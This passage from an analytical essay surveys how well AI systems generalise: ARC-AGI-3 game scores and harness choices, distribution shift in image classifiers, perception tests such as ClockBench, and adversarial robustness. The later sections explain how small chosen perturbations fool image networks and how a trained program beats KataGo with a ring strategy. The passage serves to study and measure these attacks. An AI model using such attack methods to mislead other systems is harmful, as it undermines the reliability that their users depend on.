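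In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined 160 replays of two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In a typical failure, a model correctly noticed what one action did but built a false theory of the game around it. An equivalent mistake in ls20 would be to see that a certain square rotates the key and conclude that the aim is to rotate it as often as possible.

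GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's memory features. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The squared formula exaggerates part of this rise. A model that completed every level would score 7.8% if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline, and 62.7% if it took about 1.3 times as many. That would still be a big improvement, but smaller than the eightfold rise in score. The actual rise probably reflects both fewer wasted moves and more completed levels.

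The symbolic notes that Marcus found vindicating included, according to ARC Prize, logical rules for each game and a shorthand that Astra invented for planning its moves. A rule for ls20 might be "door opens if key = door pattern". A player who has worked out this rule can plan a whole route instead of testing one move at a time, which is probably why Astra needed so few actions.

### One model, two scores

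A model playing one of these games gets the current screen, reasons about it and chooses an action, then repeats the cycle, sometimes hundreds of times. The two harnesses differ in what they keep between requests. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes this test as stripping out the model's memory after every move, but this description leaves out the notes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

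ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. The costs are for a complete run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Cost, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, adapted harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
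| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |

When Astra thought more per move, it finished the games in fewer moves, which made the runs cheaper. With the adapted harness, the amount of thinking hardly mattered. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, which suggests that much of the harness's benefit came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

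The case for the standard score is that it tests every company's model under the same conditions. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize also wants to measure the model's own intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a special harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

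OpenAI had made the case for the other score in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. It complained that the official harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after each step and cut off the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI's models keep both in normal use, summarising the history when necessary. Making a person forget their thoughts after every move would be a poor way to test how well they can learn a game.

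The adapted score seems the better measure of whether models can learn unfamiliar games. Unlike the harness in the Duke test, the adapter contains no strategies for particular games, and memory is an ordinary part of learning. The standard score is better for comparing companies or measuring progress since March. It also shows that Astra is rather poor at deciding what to write down, which could matter on jobs too long for any adapter to preserve in full.

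A smaller complaint concerns the choice of 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft shown to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. It adds that two Stanford researchers criticised OpenAI's changing figures as "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best result. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table at different effort levels, and choosing the higher one makes the model look better by only 1.3 percentage points.

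By November the standard harness limited models less, and Infobae gave 81.2% as the best score with it. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, the next Astra model, at 100.00% in an entry dated 17 November. The entry doesn't name the harness, but it was very probably an adapted one, since the same page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon by their scores with adapted harnesses. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark each year up to a fifth, but its results page in late November covered only the first three.

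### Did the companies train for the format?

The most favourable reading is that neural networks have overcome a supposed limit. Chollet himself said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. Astra learned hidden games without instructions, usually in fewer moves than people needed, so the claim that neural networks can't adapt to an unfamiliar task at all was wrong.

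A sceptic can reply that the games were new examples of a familiar type. Companies can't train on the secret test games, but they can build thousands of similar ones. There is some precedent with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had included 75% of the version 1 dataset in the training of the o3 model that ARC Prize tested in 2024. This wasn't cheating, because ARC Prize publishes training puzzles for this purpose, but it meant the puzzles were no longer an unfamiliar kind of task. The winners of the 2025 contest generated hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles to reach 24%.

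The results page offers another reason for suspicion.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet and Inkling have almost equal scores on the grid puzzles, but their scores on the games differ by about 70 points. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to learn, such a large gap would be surprising. Different harnesses or the squared scoring may explain some of it. Games also require exploration and memory, which a puzzle on a single page doesn't. Even so, a high score on versions 1 and 2 doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a different kind of task.

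Nobody outside the companies knows how much the models practised on similar games before they were tested on version 3. If they practised a lot, then *E* in Chollet's formula was large and they learned less efficiently than they appeared to. But people have also played many games by the time they try ls20, so some practice on other games doesn't disqualify a model.

Researchers could check this by testing the same models on equally new tasks that are quite unlike these games, such as a card game in which the dealer enforces the rules without stating them, or an invented measuring device with unlabelled dials. The tasks would take people about as many attempts to learn as the ARC games do. If a model learned them as efficiently as it learns the games, practice on the format could not explain its success. If it needed ten times as many attempts as people, most of the apparent gain in learning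 would be skill at one type of task.

### How much a closed world can show

Even if no company had trained on similar games, success in them might not extend far beyond them. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said the foundation had made clear at launch that saturating the test "would not represent 'proof of achieving AGI'". He called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim it was AGI. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

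Their reason is that the games are bounded and deterministic. Each has only a few controls and a definite winning position, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Success on one family of games can't show that a system can acquire all of those skills.

Broader tests from the time of Astra's release show less improvement. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's standard score on the games was eight times as high. The index combines many tests with other aims, so it might not reflect an improvement in learning. Buntz contrasts the games with a preprint in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do a piece of research. The agents could review literature,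 write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The preprint came out before Astra's release, so newer models may do better.

The way ARC chooses tasks also limits what a new version could show. Each version targets what people can do and current models can't, so models will score badly at first almost by design, even if they are improving at everything. The time they take to catch up is more informative. Models took five years to reach 87.5% on version 1, but passed 90% on version 2 within sixteen months. Astra passed 90% on version 3 in a little over five months, using the adapted harness. This fits the claim that models are becoming better learners, but companies also gave far more attention to the later versions. Five AI laboratories sponsored the development of version 3, though an academic panel audits ARC Prize's testing.

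Most unfamiliar work should be harder to learn than these games. Someone new to the university finance job that Toner described can't start over after sending a payment to the wrong account, and may not discover the mistake for weeks. A test of learning such a job would measure how many questions a model asks and how much harm it does while learning, as well as how many moves it makes. It would cost far more to build and score than a maze, which may be why researchers have so far measured efficient learning mainly in games.

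## Accuracy when the data change

The ARC games test whether a model can learn a new task. Distribution shift is a more ordinary problem, in which the task stays the same but the data change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and its pictures look different. Researchers have studied this problem longest in image recognition.

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for one common cause of failure. A shortcut is a rule that works on the standard test but stops working when conditions change. Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels, and 95% of the cows in its photographs stand on grass while 95% of the camels stand on sand. A network that uses only the background scores 95% on held-out photographs with the same proportions, and 5% if the proportions are reversed. Training favours whatever reduces the error, and using the background reduces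 it almost as well as using the animal's shape. The skin-cancer network that treated rulers as a sign of malignancy had learned a similar shortcut.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, computer vision researchers compared models mainly on the same ImageNet test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set as similar to the original as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels with the same instructions.

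Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The accuracy of the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a more lenient measure, which accepts the right answer among a model's top five guesses, the best model's drop was as large as the gains from about five years of progress.

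An obvious suspicion is that researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old test images. In that case the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They tended to lose the least, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (both in %)

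They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as well as they had originally. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that a statistical bias in matching the difficulty of the two sets explained most of the drop, leaving under four percentage points unexplained. The drop probably exaggerates the models' weakness. But in a separate experiment people did about equally well on both sets, so the networks were sensitive to differences that barely affected people's accuracy.

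Whether robustness kept pace with accuracy depends on the choice of scale, as it did for the invented scores on proving and counting.

| Old accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Gap in points | Errors on the new test for each error on the old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 46.4% | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 68.6% | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 79.7% | 10.3 | 2.0 |

As models improve, the gap in points shrinks, but the gap in error rates grows in proportion. (No model had reached 90% at the time, so the last row extends the line beyond the data.)

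### Separating robustness from accuracy

Other tests changed the pictures more. ImageNet-C, from 2019, adds blur, noise, artificial fog and other corruptions to ImageNet's test images at five strengths. ObjectNet, from the same year, contains new photographs of household objects from odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its back. Models did much worse on both. But models that are better at recognising objects in general usually also do better on these tests, so a higher score doesn't show that a model is less affected by the changes.

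Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

*ρ* = (accuracy on the changed data) − *β*(accuracy on the standard test)

Here *β* is the expected accuracy on the changed data for ordinary models with the same standard score. The line from the rebuilt ImageNet test can serve as *β* for two hypothetical models.

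| | Standard test | Predicted on new test | Actual on new test | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80% | 68.6% | 72% | +3.4 points |
| Model B | 85% | 74.2% | 73% | −1.2 points |

Model B is more accurate on both tests, but model A is more robust in this sense because its accuracy falls less than that of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions, covering artificial corruptions and unaltered photographs and videos. Developers had used some technique to make 86 of the models more robust. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on the unaltered images, and performance on artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of performance on natural changes.

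Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, though the gains were small. Three of the best examples gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points. One of them had trained on a Google collection of 300 million images. Another network trained on the same collection came out slightly below the line, so quantity alone wasn't enough.

A model can also look robust by this measure because it does badly on the standard test. Taori and colleagues tested models on video frames and scored each model by its worst result among neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people. On one set of videos, networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those built on ResNet-50, a common design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version. The researchers therefore also measured relative robustness,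 the change in accuracy on the difficult data after a developer applies a technique. A technique is useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the straight-line pattern beyond ImageNet, in satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other kinds of data. Accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on changed data regardless of the network's design, training set size or training time.

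Defenders of scaling can take this as support, because it means that raising accuracy on standard tests also raises it on unfamiliar data. Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same for text, where the loss on books fell along with the loss on web pages. Critics can point out that the models were still less accurate on unfamiliar data than on the standard tests, and that almost nothing raised their accuracy on unfamiliar data above what their standard accuracy predicted.

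The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for some artificial corruptions and for a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that the relationship could even reverse, so that models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on changed data. Wrong labels in the training data and image details irrelevant to the answer were together enough to cause this.

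Labelling errors and shortcuts might interact. If some photographs of cows are labelled "horse", a network can fit these mistakes only by giving weight to irrelevant details, such as a particular fence. This does little harm on new photographs from the same farms, but it can do a lot of harm elsewhere. Shortcuts make this worse, because a network that relies on grass has even more irrelevant detail to use. A hospital therefore can't assume that the most accurate model on its old scans will be the best on scans from the new machine.

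### CLIP and the value of varied data

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was far above the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. One network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each caption. Training made the two lists similar when the picture and caption belonged together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without being trained on ImageNet's examples.

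OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way, which had the same accuracy on the standard test.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The rebuilt ImageNet test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2% | 60.2% |

Recht's line predicts 64.4% on the rebuilt test for a model with CLIP's standard accuracy. CLIP scored 5.7 points above that, which is its effective robustness. On ObjectNet and the sketches, the difference between the two models was much larger. When OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet's training photographs, the model's accuracy rose by about nine points on the standard test but fell slightly, on average, on the changed data. This fits the idea of shortcuts, since the extra training taught the model regularities that held only for ImageNet.

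CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including its use of captions, its training method and the variety of its training images. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately and found that the variety of the images accounted for most of CLIP's gain in robustness, while captions and the training method contributed little or nothing.

Critics can object that CLIP may already have seen images like those in the tests, since the web is full of sketches, blurred snapshots and chairs on their backs. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined this in two studies. In the first, they removed the training images that most resembled the test images and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, which suggests that CLIP was not merely matching near copies. In the second, they separated natural photographs from drawings and other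 renditions. Models trained on only one kind did considerably worse on the other, so a substantial part of CLIP's success with sketches came from having seen sketches.

### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

LAION-C, which appeared in 2025, tests the objection more directly. Its creators, including Geirhos, argued that ImageNet-C no longer measures performance on unfamiliar images, because web collections such as LAION, a large public set of captioned images, already contain plenty of blur and compression. They invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web, including one that rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of many smaller pictures.

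Many models, including general assistants such as GPT-4o, had difficulty with these images. But the best models matched or beat the best of the people the researchers tested under laboratory conditions. People had usually done better in earlier comparisons of this kind. The result is some of the best evidence that training on varied data helps models handle changes absent from those data.

However, this evidence covers only the skill of naming the main object in a picture, which image models have been trained on more than anything else. The distortions are also artificial, and Taori's 2020 results give some reason to doubt that success on artificial changes carries over to natural ones.

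Whether improvement from wider training data counts as generalisation depends on what someone needs to know. A car trained on snow is safer in snow, and that matters to its passengers however the improvement came about. But a developer who has to predict how the car will drive in its first sandstorm needs to know whether training on snow, fog and rain has made it better at handling weather in general, which good scores in snow don't show.

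### Counting, tracing and comparing

Perception involves more than naming objects. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a test of tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. One task is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels along it. Others are to count patches of grassland in an aerial view or find shapes that match a template. The test has 85 questions, made up of 17 tasks with five pictures each. A program generates each picture as a plain drawing, so the correct answer is known exactly, and an image model then redraws it to look like a photograph.

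In the July 2026 results, three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and failed every question in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. With only 85 questions, GPT-5.5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but chance can't explain the gap between the models and people.

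Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold but improved accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, the model was no more accurate with the picture than without it.

Zhang and colleagues found that models usually lost the path within the first one or two steps, so an accumulation of occasional errors can't be the main cause of the failures. The models also undercounted in crowded pictures and tended to answer that nothing had changed when comparing two panels. In some series of runs, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference.

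Letting models write and run their own image-processing code raised the best score to 50.6%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Code worked fairly well for cropping out a template and measuring how closely each shape matched it, but badly for tracing paths, where two of the three systems tested solved no more than 3 of 25 questions. A model with poor perception also can't easily check the output of its tools. In one maze, the code treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the model accepted a route that ran through the hedge.

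ActiveVision doesn't strictly measure robustness, because it has no familiar version for comparison, and the models may be bad at tracing any line. The pictures are also synthetic, and companies have released stronger models since July. On a test of specialised charts described in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra 71%. Perception may therefore have improved, although reading a chart is a different skill from following a rope.

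### Learning to read clocks

ClockBench, created by Alek Safar, has been running long enough to show a trend. It asks 720 questions, four about each of 180 pictures of analogue clocks, many with unusual faces. Models first have to say what time the clock shows, or that its hands are in an impossible position. The other questions, listed on the ClockBench page *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, involve adding or subtracting time, rotating a hand and changing the time zone. At the launch in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models had difficulty reading the clocks, but when they read the time correctly, they nearly always got these calculations right as well.

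| Date | Best model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The first and last rows come from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026), and the middle row comes from Stanford HAI, whose chapter summary gives the model's score as 50.1%. Only five people were tested for the human results at launch, but the rise in the models' scores is far too large to depend on that. In a year, the best model's error rate fell from nearly seven clocks in eight to one in three.

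The models also made bigger mistakes. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Mixing up the hands would produce errors of that size, such as reading 2:20 as about 4:12.

As with ActiveVision, long reasoning did not guarantee success. On an older version of the ClockBench leaderboard, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, while the version trained to think before answering scored 14.4%. A chain of thought can't correct a reading if the model never located the clock hands properly.

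Photographs of clocks used as training data are also heavily skewed towards one time, because advertisers nearly always set watches to 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks. When the request didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it specified three other times in digits, the 20 most current models drew all three correctly in only 34% of images. Adding a drawing of the correct dial raised this to 75%. Models that read clocks may learn from photographs with the same bias, although reading a clock is a different task from drawing one.

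Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Stanford HAI concludes that the failures come more from how models combine several visual cues than from the training data. That may be right, but the same result would follow if the 5,000 images were too alike.

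Illingworth explains the rise much as Karpathy might, by noting that questions about clocks have correct answers and that anyone can generate labelled examples. Safar keeps the full set of questions private, which makes memorisation unlikely, but a company can still train a model on clocks it generates itself. As with the ARC games, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from such training. Tests on pressure gauges, kitchen scales and car speedometers would help, because these also have pointers and dials. If a new model improved as much on those as on clocks, training on clock faces alone would be unlikely to explain its improvement.

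### Has robustness kept pace?

In the ImageNet era, robustness in object recognition improved along with accuracy but hardly ever faster. Later, CLIP was much more robust than ResNet-101 although its standard accuracy was no higher, mainly because its training images were more varied. This counts against the claim that neural networks cannot avoid relying on the shortcuts in their training data. It gives less support to the claim that scale alone removes those shortcuts, since Taori's two networks were trained on the same 300 million images, yet one was more robust than expected from its standard accuracy and the other was less.

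Nobody has comparable measurements for counting, tracing and reading dials. Low scores on ActiveVision could mean that models have these skills but fail to apply them to realistic pictures, or that they never had them. Researchers could easily find out, because every ActiveVision photograph is based on a plain drawing with the same correct answer. If a model solved 80% of the drawings but 10% of the photographs, the problem would be robustness, and training on more varied pictures might fix it. If it solved 10% of both, developers would first have to teach it the basic skills, such as tracing a line.

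## Resistance to inputs chosen to cause errors

An adversary, unlike fog or a new scanner, looks for a change that will cause an error, and a tiny one is often enough. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image networks mislabelled pictures that had been altered too slightly for people to notice. The same altered picture often caused errors in a second network trained on other examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the best-known case. A network that had labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99% confidence, though a person would still see the same panda.

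Researchers call inputs chosen to cause errors adversarial examples. Resistance to them may well have improved slowly, and several years of comparable measurements can be used to check this.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to inputs chosen to cause errors because, over small distances, a network behaves much like a weighted sum. A sum over thousands of numbers can change a lot when each number changes a little.

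A simple classifier could tell horses from deer by multiplying every number in a picture by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "horse" and a negative one means "deer". The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one picture of a horse scores 0.50.

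An adversary may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Lowering a number with a positive weight, or raising one with a negative weight, reduces the score by about 0.00031. Doing this to all 3,072 numbers reduces the score by 0.96, to −0.46, and the classifier labels the horse a deer.

The effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of values in the input. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of that number.

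| Numbers in the picture | Typical shift from random changes | Shift from chosen changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 3,072 | 0.017 | 0.96 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels) | 0.12 | 47 |

(The score of an unaltered picture may also grow with the picture's size, so the ratio between the two columns matters more than the figures themselves.) This is why a network can cope well with random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

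Anyone who has the network's weights can easily find changes to an image that will cause errors, because the calculus used in training to work out how each weight affects the error can also be applied to each pixel. But this doesn't explain why networks end up with weights that make them so sensitive to these changes, when people looking at the same pictures are not.

### Training on the worst case

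The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network practises on altered pictures. Its usual formula contains two opposed goals:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ the maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

- *x* is a picture and *y* its correct label. The average runs over all the pictures and labels that the network is meant to handle.
- *δ* is the change to the picture, and *S* is the set of changes that the adversary may make. For CIFAR-10, *S* usually contains every change that moves no number by more than 8/255.
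- *θ* stands for the network's weights, and *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) is its output for the altered picture.
- *L* is the error.

The inner problem is to find the most harmful change to each picture, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the error low even then. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the software approximates it. It starts from a small random change. Then, ten times, it works out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the error, moves the number by 2/255 in that direction, and trims any number that has gone past the limit. After that, it adjusts the weights.

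Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation needed for a training step with ten rounds of this search at nine times that of an ordinary step.

### Seven years of defences on small pictures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the best results for CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit. The rows up to 2020 come from the leaderboard, and the later ones from Bartoldson and colleagues, whose own network set the 2024 record.

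| Year of publication | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Record accuracy on attacked pictures rose by about 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 in the next four years. The 2024 network still got more than a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, while the best ordinary networks get nearly 100% of unaltered pictures right on the same task. Later defences may have done better.

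These scores are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. Developers have often overestimated their own defences. RobustBench's organisers set up the leaderboard because it was still unclear, after more than 2,000 papers, which methods worked. One network from 2019, which its developers had presented as a defence, scored 0.28% on the leaderboard.

The scores also depend on what the adversary is allowed to do. A different rule limits the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one number. Under a common version of that rule, the best network of 2020 scored 80.53%. A network's robustness can only be stated for a particular rule, and real attackers don't have to follow one.

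### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked whether this problem was unsolved only because nobody had used enough computation. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fitted a formula like Hoffmann's for language models, with extra terms for how closely the artificial pictures resembled real ones.

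Some of their findings favour scaling, since more data, better data and more computation all helped. The previous record network had been too large for the amount of data it trained on, much as Gopher had been. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under attack, compared with the earlier network's 70.69%. Training a larger network for longer produced the 2024 record.

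The formula projects that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the number of operations their record network took, which was a little over 10²¹.

The exact figure deserves little trust because it extends a fitted curve far beyond the data, and the loss formulas for language models became less accurate over much shorter extrapolations. It also applies to only one family of networks and one way of training them. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands for more computation alone to be a practical solution. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress needs more efficient training methods and better network designs.

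### The pictures that fooled people too

A ceiling of 90% might mean that one attacked picture in ten no longer matches its label. To test this, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network had got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would also have labelled correctly the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the projected ceiling.

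The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid, partly using GPT-4 as a fourth viewer. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something that looked like a different category, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, the attack had left nothing recognisable.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's from 90.46% to 96.46%. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the test, but the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 percentage points.

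The study was very small, with three researchers judging their own network's mistakes. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, and nobody can run the same search on a human brain. People might do considerably worse against an attack designed for them.

### Did robustness lag behind the forecasts?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts that compared progress on this problem with progress on others. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each test. The tests were CIFAR-10 under attack; MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects; and Something Something v2, which tests recognition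 of what is happening in short videos.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only one of the four to fall short. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, as a sign that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety.

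The robustness score was still within the range the forecasters thought plausible, while the scores on MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges to which they had given a 90% chance. The bigger surprise was therefore how fast the other abilities improved. The best MATH score had been about 7% until Google published a score of 50.3% for its Minerva model on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, mathematics would have fallen short of its forecast too.

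The following year gives better evidence. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. The original forecast for MATH was 21%. Even after updating their predictions in 2022, Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the MMLU score, though the MATH score fell within their predicted range. Steinhardt had also published forecasts by then, and his were much more accurate. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his predictions for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He writes in *Forecasting AI Overview* that the original forecasters generally kept underpredicting progress.

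He gave no robustness result for 2023, but the RobustBench record includes one. The best score under attack had risen by less than one point between October 2020 and June 2022. In 2023 it reached 71.07%, roughly what the forecasters had expected a year earlier. In a year, errors fell by more than half on MMLU, by almost two fifths on MATH, and by about an eighth on attacked pictures. Robustness improved more slowly than performance on MMLU and MATH, both in percentage points and in the share of errors eliminated.

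This supports the claim that progress was slower in these years and on these tests, but it doesn't show why. Companies were spending heavily on language models, while mainly academics were interested in CIFAR-10 images altered to cause errors. Training Chinchilla took a few hundred times as much computation as training the record network of 2024. With equal effort on both problems, the difference would probably have been smaller, though the projection of 10³⁰ operations suggests it would not have disappeared.

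### Beating a superhuman Go program

Image classifiers might be a special case, since people can't see the changes and no network has to deal with them in ordinary use. In the board game Go, people can see every move, and programs ordinarily have to respond to opponents who are trying to beat them. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a neural network program that plays far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

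The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. Its most effective strategy is to draw KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surround the ring. Even a moderately good player would notice the danger, but KataGo fails to protect the ring until it is too late. The strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and strong human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

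Defences have helped only in part. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on examples of the attack, repeatedly training an attacker and a defender against each other, and replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could defeat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring.

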